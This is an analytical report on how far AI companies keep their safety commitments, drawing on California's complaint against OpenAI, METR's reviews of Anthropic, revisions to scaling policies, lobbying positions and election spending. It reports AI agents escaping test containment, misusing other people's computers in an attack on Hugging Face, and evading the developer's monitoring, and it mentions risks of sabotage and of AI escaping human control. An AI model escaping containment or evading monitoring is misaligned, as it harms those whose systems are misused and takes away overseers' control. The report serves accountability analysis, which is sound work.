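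California's central allegation is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The state says the company assured them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. California alleges that the test environment was flawed, that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and that it removed safeguards from them during experiments. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

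California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, it will have evidence on follow-through that scorecards could not have included, because outsiders can't see whether a company obeys its internal rules.

According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. That reply matters for predicting what OpenAI will do next, but it doesn't show whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate when it made them.

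Two of the state's allegations are easier to believe than others because a company has little reason to invent such facts about itself. The state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If OpenAI did learn of the attack that way, its monitoring failed to detect a major attack by its own agents. The count of more than 80 is harder to interpret without knowing how serious each case was or how many tests OpenAI ran.

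The claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety is an inference, and the company can dispute it with evidence. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Companies often dispute how much they must hand over, so until a judge rules, this is weak evidence of anything worse than a routine legal dispute.

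The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans deceptive business practices in any industry. If the state wins under that law, AI companies will risk liability for describing their safety practices inaccurately, even in a blog post that no AI statute requires. Promises made after such a ruling would be more believable, but companies might make fewer of them.

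### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's record is easier to examine because the company gave an outside organization, METR, access to internal data. In its November 2026 reviews, METR used that data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

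Anthropic had assessed the same question in its August risk report, and METR judged that the report understated the acceleration. A company that underestimates the acceleration will apply its safeguards late. At double the earlier pace, the six months that may pass between risk reports now bring as much progress as a year used to.

Anthropic kept its promise to publish the report. It would get the point under a rubric like the one for the White House commitments, because the report exists and covers the subject. METR's criticism is about whether the report was right, and judging that takes expertise and internal data.

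Most readers can't judge METR's criticism either, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for it. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up their own research. That is plausible, but it would also be a convenient reason to give if the evidence were embarrassing. METR said the redactions covered its best evidence, so readers at least know how much is missing.

METR could criticise Anthropic in such detail only because Anthropic gave it access. A lab that refused access would have no such criticism on its record, but that wouldn't show that its risk reports were more accurate. A fair comparison between companies has to account for how closely outsiders were able to examine each one. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access and allowing it to publish, but Anthropic's next estimate of its own progress deserves more scepticism than its last one did.

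Five days after METR's assessment of AI-accelerated progress, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for such progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files with American regulators to sell shares to the public. The threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it, so the policy lets Anthropic rely on what it expects from future models. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could also have reached it independently.

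### Why filings and court records carry more weight

A statement is better evidence when a false one would be expensive. If a registration document contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. If the false statement were in an ordinary press release, they would usually have to show that the company lied or was reckless. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable for the registration document, so they have reason to check it.

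A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter where a lab makes a claim. Suppose that half of all labs have sound containment, and that 95% of those would say so in either a blog post or a securities filing. Among labs with poor containment, 80% would claim in a blog post that it was sound, but only 30% would risk the claim in a filing. The blog post should then raise an observer's estimate that the lab's containment is sound from 50% to 54%, while the filing should raise it from 50% to 76%.

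Filings can be biased too. Lawyers fill them with warnings about things that may never happen, because a company that has warned investors is harder to sue. A lab selling shares may also want investors to believe that its research is accelerating. Anthropic's statement is therefore better evidence of what the company officially concluded than of how fast its research is going. It helps observers judge follow-through mainly because Anthropic can't easily deny later that its own threshold applied. They can now check whether the company does what its policy requires above that threshold.

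Court records vary more in reliability. A complaint is one side's account, and lawyers need only a reasonable basis for what they put in it. Better evidence comes later, when each side must hand over documents and witnesses must testify under oath. A judge or jury may then decide which account is right. But many cases settle before that, and the public may never see the documents. If OpenAI settles without admitting wrongdoing, observers will still not know whether its assurances were misleading.

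Press releases have some value as evidence. California's case is about public statements, and SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Press releases are most believable when a company reports something that hurts it, such as an accident nobody else had discovered.

### Whether companies keep the promises that cost least

The White House scores allow a rough test of whether the promises companies keep are mostly the easy ones. The table shows how many of the sixteen companies earned the point for each promise in Wang and colleagues' detailed scores.

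| Promise | Companies with the point |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body that shares safety standards | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 |
| Red-team models internally | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
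| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The results at the top of the table fit the suspicion that companies kept the easier promises. Describing a product takes little effort, and every company met the promise to join a body just by belonging to a consortium run by a government institute. Testing a model for every listed risk takes specialists and time, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had done it.

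Companies seem most likely to keep promises that bring them some benefit, whether or not those promises are cheap to keep. Safety research is expensive, yet twelve companies got the point for it, perhaps because research attracts staff and improves products as well as reducing risk. The bar for that point was also low. Helping citizens understand AI is cheap, yet no company got the point for it. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but Wang and colleagues decided that this didn't improve the public's understanding of AI.

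Secrecy complicates the comparison. Testing and security are expensive, but it is hard for companies to show outsiders that they have done them without revealing sensitive information. Some of the companies without a point may have done the work and not disclosed it.

The Seoul commitments follow a similar pattern. Publishing a framework is much easier than holding back a model, and at first it may have helped a company's reputation almost as much. An early comment, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, observed that people mostly noticed which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what it said or whether the company followed it. The most demanding part of the pledge, not deploying a model whose risks are too high, applies only when a company has such a model. Until then, the company's compliance doesn't help to predict its behaviour. The institute's experts also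 found that four leading companies had since weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, which changes the promise rather than breaching it.

### Reading a new promise against the record

An observer should judge a new promise by how well the company has kept similarly hard promises that outsiders could check. The company's overall score is a poor substitute, because many kept promises that were easy can hide a bad record on the hard ones.

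Suppose a lab has made ten promises that were cheap to keep, and kept nine. It has also made four that were expensive to keep. It kept one of these and broke another, and outsiders can't tell whether it kept the other two. The lab has therefore kept ten of the twelve promises that outsiders can check, or 83%. If it now promises a yearly outside audit, which is expensive, 83% is too high an estimate of how likely it is to follow through. The lab has kept between one and three of its four expensive promises, so a better estimate is between 25% and 75%.

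The earlier calculation can now include the lab's estimated reliability of 25% to 75%. If a bill requiring the audit has a 20% chance of passing, the expected floor is 0.2 audits a year, and the pledge of one audit a year would exceed it by 0.8 if the lab were certain to keep its promise. Reliability matters only in the 80% of cases where the bill fails, so the expected excess is between 0.2 and 0.6 audits a year. The reliability estimate is based on only four promises, so one newly discovered breach should change it substantially.

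The lab can narrow the range. It could let an outsider check whether it kept the two promises whose outcomes are unknown, or it could design the new promise so that a failure would be obvious, for instance by naming the auditor and the publication date in advance. If a lab with a doubtful record refuses to do either, the observer should use the lower figure.

The record also has to cover the same kind of promise as the new one. Anthropic published its August risk report, so it would probably keep a promise to publish the next one. A promise to estimate its own rate of progress accurately needs an outside check, given METR's findings. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public remains unresolved until a court decides it or the company admits it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents escaped, so a new promise from the company to contain its models should get little credit until outsiders have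 tested the containment.

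## What companies did when a promise became costly or the legal threat receded

Kept promises are easier to interpret if the reasons for keeping them have changed, for instance because an expected law became unlikely. A lab that was only preparing for the law would then probably lose interest in its promises, while one concerned about the risk would probably still keep them.

Suppose a lab adopts a precaution, and an observer thinks the lab is equally likely to be concerned about risk or merely preparing for a law. The law then fails. If 80% of concerned labs and 30% of the others keep the precaution, the probability that this lab is concerned about risk rises to 73% if it keeps the precaution and falls to 22% if it drops it.

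Commercial pressure can make even a concerned lab give up a promise. Suppose concerned and unconcerned labs are equally common, and fiercer competition cuts the share that keep a precaution to 50% of concerned labs and 10% of unconcerned ones. A lab that keeps the precaution is then 83% likely to be concerned about risk, and a lab that drops it is 36% likely. Heavy competition therefore makes a kept promise stronger evidence of a lab's priorities and an abandoned one weaker evidence.

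### A legal threat that receded unevenly

In January 2025 the Trump administration began turning federal policy against AI regulation. CSIS contrasts the mood with that of 2023, when OpenAI openly argued for licensing the most powerful models. The American and British governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it.

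New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August, and California enacted SB 53 in September. A company planning around the law would have kept publishing frameworks and assessing risks, since these laws were about to require both. It would have been more willing to drop promises that no legislature was close to requiring, such as one to stop training.

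This test runs until about April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model revived federal interest in safety. Competition also grew during that time. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, it cited both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The stakes have risen further since then, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement.

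### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest revision history of any safety framework. The first version took effect in September 2023 and sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards at each higher level (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards for the level it was reaching. In its submission on responsible scaling to the British government, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

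The 2023 policy also said that a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. GovAI notes that the policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the new wording, quoted here from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic made this change before the 2024 presidential election, so the federal retreat of 2025 can't explain it.

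| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Widens the exception for competitors' conduct; allows six months between tests instead of three; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance; adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its security must withstand | Weaker |
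| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals | Less restraint, more disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause; clarifies the research threshold | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
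| 3.4, July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction; guarantees full reports to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Mixed |

Two of these changes came just as a promise was about to become hard to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time. That month it also decided that its security at that level need not stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, while the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument much earlier.

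Even so, Anthropic kept most of this promise at considerable expense. It expected that meeting the security standard would take 5% to 10% of its employees working on security or related tasks. No American law required this, although the EU's duties, which include security, would take effect in less than three months.

In February 2026 Anthropic came close to another threshold. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to acceptable levels. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its log of policy updates. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. In the meantime Anthropic had published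 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done some of the work the old threshold would have required.

Version 3.0 also removed the general promise to pause. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its remaining promises don't cover. It now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

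Anthropic gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded labs' safety commitments were worthless. GovAI's researchers were more sympathetic. They noted that the exception had always made the promise conditional, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they said Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding.

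Anthropic's mention of the political climate fits two explanations. A company that had adopted its policy to prepare for a law would loosen it once the law looked unlikely. But a company that cared about risk might decide that pausing alone was pointless if no law would make its competitors pause too. Anthropic gave the second explanation. The October 2024 change gives it some support, because Anthropic was already worried about competitors before federal policy changed.

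Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers and dropped a commitment to keep assessing cyberattacks, without explaining either change. SB 53 covers all three, so Anthropic still has to address them in its compliance framework for models above the law's threshold. Anthropic also still acted on the risk of cyberattacks, restricting Mythos two months after version 3.0 because of the model's hacking ability.

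### Changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) added an exception for competitors' conduct. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", but didn't say by how much.

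Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. It could let the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI's conditions reduce that risk somewhat, but the company decides whether it has met them. Competition explains the clause better than a receding federal law does, because no American law had required OpenAI to keep its safeguards at any particular level.

The law may better explain why OpenAI dropped manipulation from its framework in the same revision. Fortune notes that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice at the time had also made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI dropped the risk when European rules looked likely to be lenient, then addressed it again in its compliance document after the final Code had included it. Anticipatory compliance would produce this pattern, although OpenAI may have changed its view of the danger for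 other reasons.

The Decoder cites reports that OpenAI had also significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". More automated testing can be faster and just as thorough, so shorter reviews alone don't show that standards fell.

Companies also became slower to report on their models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but took about three weeks to publish its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that the model wasn't at the frontier. Critics answered that people could already use both models. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 to report publicly on significant new models. SB 53 has since made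 it harder for large developers to delay a report on a new frontier model.

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Its new principles refer instead to human oversight, international law and human rights, which leaves Google to decide which weapons are acceptable. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Human rights groups objected that the change removed a clear limit on a dangerous use.

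Google announced the change about two weeks after President Trump took office, but even under President Biden, no law requiring the promise had been imminent. The prospect of military contracts and a friendlier relationship with the new administration more likely explains the change than relief from regulation does. The promise had depended on the opinion of Google's staff and the public, which by 2025 was no longer enough to keep it in place.

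### Which promises survived

| Promise | Was a law about to require it in 2025? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, in California, New York and the EU | Anthropic and OpenAI kept theirs and added compliance documents |
| Report on a model at release | Yes, in California | Google was late and OpenAI skipped a report in spring 2025; the law now requires reports on frontier models |
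| Address manipulation | Uncertain until the EU finished its Code in July 2025 | OpenAI dropped it, then covered it for compliance |
| Pause when safeguards fall behind | No | Anthropic replaced it with narrower promises |
| Keep safeguards whatever competitors do | No | OpenAI added an exception; Anthropic already had one |
| Refuse to develop weapons | No | Google dropped it |
| Maintain strong safeguards against biological weapons | Partly, since the laws require risk assessment but leave the safeguards largely to companies | Anthropic kept them |

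Companies were generally better at keeping promises backed by law, as anticipatory compliance predicts. But legislators tend to enact what companies already do, so the promises that become law also tend to be easier to keep, as publishing a framework is far easier than stopping a training run.

This can be misleading. Suppose companies keep 90% of cheap promises and 40% of expensive ones, whether or not a law is coming. If legislators plan to require ten promises, eight cheap and two expensive, companies will keep an average of 8. They will keep an average of only 5 from another ten that no legislature wants to require, if two of those are cheap and eight are expensive. The planned law will appear to have made companies keep three more promises, even though it had no effect.

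Comparing promises that cost about the same is therefore more informative. Addressing manipulation is much cheaper than pausing, yet OpenAI dropped that promise while the law was uncertain, which suggests that the law mattered. Anthropic's biological safeguards suggest the opposite, because they are expensive and stricter than any American law requires, yet Anthropic kept them in version 3.0 as something it would do regardless of competitors. Two cases are too few to settle how much the law mattered, but they show that neither law nor cost explains every decision.

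### A restriction the government wanted removed

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

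This case is unusually informative because the government was pushing against the restriction. Anthropic can't have been complying early with a law the government didn't want to pass. Export and security rules don't explain its refusal either, because the customer was the department in charge of national security.

Reputation might partly explain Anthropic's refusal. Many of its employees joined because of its stance on safety, and backing down in public could have driven some of them away. The company also argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and any developer might worry about being blamed for a fatal mistake. But Anthropic risked far more than a single contract, so refusal would have been profitable only if these benefits were large.

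Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in the same week. The two decisions suggest that it was willing to give up a lot to control how customers used its models, but less willing to risk falling behind in developing them. The dispute is therefore probably a better guide to how Anthropic will handle other dangerous uses than to whether it will slow down.

### Other sacrifices without a clear legal reason

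Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the dispute among nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine criticisms, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. They included version 3.0, $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and called the spending ordinary business.

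Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's examples were big sacrifices for Anthropic, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make several of them. An observer can check whether such considerations explain each sacrifice.

| Act | Cost | Law behind it | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses to drop its restrictions on military use | Federal business and a damaging security label | None | Reputation with staff and customers; blame for accidents |
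| Anthropic sets very strict biological safeguards | Some blocked legitimate research; a selling point for competitors | Laws require risk assessment but not this strictness | Liability for an attack |
| Anthropic turns away companies controlled from China | Lost sales | Export and security rules may cover part of it | Favour with the US government; protection from copying |
| Moonshot removes cyberattack material from training | A lower score on a hacking test | European duties may cover part of it | Chinese rules; reputation abroad |

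Anthropic's biological safeguards are fairly good evidence that it is concerned about risk. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that competitors sometimes use that strictness to win customers. If liability were the only reason for the safeguards, competitors would have the same reason to be strict. Anthropic may simply be more afraid of lawsuits, but its own tests had also found worrying signs that models could help people make biological weapons, and it had blocked possible attempts to do so.

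Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China is harder to credit as voluntary leadership. It cost Anthropic revenue, but it matched the US government's wish to keep advanced AI from China and protected the company's commercial interests, because a competitor with access to Claude can train its own models on Claude's answers.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot sacrificed some of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot later let anyone download the model. A developer can't monitor or block misuse once people run a model on their own computers, so any protection has to be in the model itself.

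The 9.5-point loss measures what Moonshot gave up, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The previous model scored only 33%, so hackers still got a much more capable tool. They could also try to restore the missing skills by training the model further. Moonshot deserves credit for making the increase smaller than it would have been.

Other explanations are plausible. The EU can now fine developers, and its rules on cyberattack risks apply to the most capable open models if their developers offer them in Europe. Chinese regulators may also have wanted the change, and a company seeking foreign customers has reason to avoid becoming known for supplying hacking tools. An observer who doesn't know whether the European rules cover this model can't give Moonshot full credit for going beyond the law.

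### Honest revision or retreat

There is a good argument for letting companies revise their promises. They have to write safety frameworks for models that don't exist yet, so they will get some things wrong. If outsiders treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will promise less or keep rules that no longer make sense.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, including a set of tests that finished three days late. The company extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the tight schedule had made staff put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The reason was sensible, but the new interval was much longer than it needed to be to cover a three-day delay.

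GovAI makes a similar case for version 3.0. Anthropic could have honored its promise to pause and fallen behind, or left the promise in its policy and used the exception later. The exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. A strict threshold can also discourage a company from admitting that a model has crossed it. GovAI concluded that being honest about these constraints was better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't follow.

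A company that openly weakens a promise has still weakened it. Adequate notice, specific reasons and a replacement of equal strength are signs that the company is learning from experience rather than lowering its standards.

Notice of a change is more useful before the change takes effect. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it came into force, so outsiders could criticise the decision but couldn't influence it. A month's notice would have been little trouble for the company. Knowing how close the company was to having to keep the old promise would also help. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the policy's highest levels, which is true, but it had just said that a lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out.

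A company that drops a commitment should give reasons specific enough to check. Anthropic did so when it dropped its promise to pause, because outsiders can examine whether its tests are ambiguous and whether the highest level of security is achievable. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, but the new version gives no reason for that change.

An observer can judge a replacement promise by imagining a situation where the old one would have applied and asking what the new one requires. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can automate AI research, its safeguards are inadequate, and two competitors with weak safeguards are just as far along. The original policy would have required a pause. The current one requires more disclosure but restricts Anthropic less, because it lets the company continue if it publishes a report that explains the risks and why it thinks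 the benefits justify them.

Anthropic replaced one of its safety goals with stronger ones. The original goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Once it had done so, in April 2026, Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. It has also kept publishing the reports it promised in version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers an unreleased model as well as public ones. This record suggests that the company took its new promises seriously, though they are easier to keep than a promise to pause.

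Anthropic later showed that it could still hold models back. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the legal threat had returned after the November elections. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have done the same in early 2026, when Washington had little interest in regulation.

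Critics doubt that it would go far enough in any case. Earlier that month, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The 2023 policy required a pause as soon as safeguards fell behind, which outsiders can check much more easily than what the company's leaders believe.

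If Anthropic dropped its promise because it would lose too much by stopping alone, it should want a law that makes its competitors stop too. GovAI's review of version 3.0 made this point and judged that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

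## What companies ask of lawmakers

GovAI's criticism of Anthropic suggests checking any lab's promises against its requests to legislators. A company that already follows a practice should lose little if a law requires it, so opposition to that law needs an explanation.

Suppose a lab has promised to spend $10 million a year on outside tests, and a bill would require the same tests of every lab and add $1 million a year in paperwork. If the lab is certain to keep testing, the bill costs it only the $1 million and makes its competitors pay for tests too. If there is a 40% chance that the lab will want to stop, the bill's expected cost rises to $5 million a year, which is the paperwork plus 40% of the $10 million for tests. Fierce opposition therefore suggests that the lab values its freedom to drop the promise.

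Companies can use that freedom well, for example by switching to better tests. A bill may also be badly drafted. Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee that SB 1047 could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. Conflicting state rules are another reasonable complaint, since a company that operates nationwide has to track every version and follow the strictest. A company with such an objection can usually propose wording it would accept, so its amendments are more informative than a bare "support" or "oppose".

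### Positions on six measures

The table draws on the companies' letters and policy pages, news reports, the European Commission's 2025 list of companies that signed the Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's record of company positions. A dash means these documents record no position.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | EU Code of Practice | Federal override of state law |
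|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then cautiously favourable | Endorsed before signing | — | Supported | Signed | Opposes, unless the federal law matches its own proposal |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance in 2025; later said it had supported the bill | Later said it had supported the bill | Supported | Signed | Supports, once a federal framework covers the same risks |
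| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Signed | Wants federal leadership; no explicit position |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade groups opposed | No comment | Refused | Supported in 2025 |
| Microsoft | — | — | — | — | Signed | Criticises the current patchwork |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No comment | Signed the safety chapter only | No public stance |

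Support that a company announces after a bill becomes law deserves little credit, because it can't help the bill pass. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance on the bill from OpenAI, which had instead urged Newsom to align California with federal and global rules.

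OpenAI's support for Illinois SB 315 is better evidence. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, Moore (2026) reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in the state capital and backed the bill while it was still in committee. Anthropic also supported a stricter House bill that added child protection rules for chatbots. A month earlier, Munis (2026) had reported that the two companies were backing opposing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a disaster.

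Trade groups make the other companies' positions harder to judge. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, asked legislators to oppose SB 315. Google, Meta and xAI didn't respond to questions about the bill, according to a news report reproduced on longform.social. A company may disagree with a group it belongs to, but it can also let the group make arguments that would embarrass the company. Google's membership is therefore weaker evidence of its position than its own letter of concern about SB 1047, which ThePrint reported along with one from Meta.

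Summaries of these positions can mislead too. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. In its letter to the bill's author, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill could drive companies out of California. It did not object to outside evaluations or incident reports.

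OpenAI's position on federal law has changed more than the table shows. In March 2025 it proposed that companies that voluntarily let the government review their models should get "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security" (Insurance Journal, 2025). This was openly an offer of preemptive self-regulation, in which companies would accept voluntary testing to avoid state law. By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wanted Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models, and supported overriding state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

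OpenAI may have changed its mind because models became more capable, but Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) also describes a tactical reason. The industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing, so OpenAI turned to seeking state safety laws "that the industry can live with".

### What five companies want next

The companies disagree most about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison that Tech Policy Press published in November, set out what five of them have proposed:

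- **Anthropic** wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It would assign outside assessors to companies at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.
- **OpenAI** wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's main testing body, but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to halt a release.
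- **Google** wants an industry-funded body under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to it before releasing a significantly more capable one.
- **Microsoft** proposed licences for releasing powerful models and for the data centres that train them, but in a document from 2023, so this is weak evidence of what it wants now.
- **Meta** rejects review before release. It would give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

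Anthropic's request is the most demanding, but asking for a strict law costs a company little if the law is unlikely to pass. Suppose a licensing regime would cost a lab $1 billion, and the lab's endorsement raises the chance of such a law by one percentage point. The endorsement then costs the lab an expected $10 million, and the gain in reputation might easily be worth that much.

A company's draft bill shows what it wants from lawmakers better than its essays do, because legislators can adopt the text as it stands. Anthropic's draft of October 2026 uses a test of foreseeable and imminent danger, which is narrower than the power to block any model that poses a "significant risk".

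OpenAI's general statements also need checking against particular bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) counts independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI has supported. Yet OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts Senate's proposal for outside assessments every four months. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants audits but less often, and the cost of audits depends largely on their frequency.

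Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed four more California bills in September 2026, including one on standards for AI auditors. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements could still help prevent a veto but came too late to strengthen the bills. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

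### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs dominated the AI industry's political spending. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

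| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, technology investors | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action, for public education and policy work |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Public First's super PAC |
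| Meta | $65 million | Four super PACs for state elections |
| OpenAI | Nothing | — |

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) uses federal filings to list the gifts to Leading the Future, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) uses the same kind of record for what Amodei gave. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* takes its figure for Meta from the New York Times.

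The fundraising totals that groups announce are less reliable than their filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a CNBC article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but the filings show $75.5 million for its main super PAC by the end of March 2026. Affiliated groups may hold some of the difference. Donors can also give less than they pledged, as when the Brockmans gave only half of the $50 million that Leading the Future had announced.

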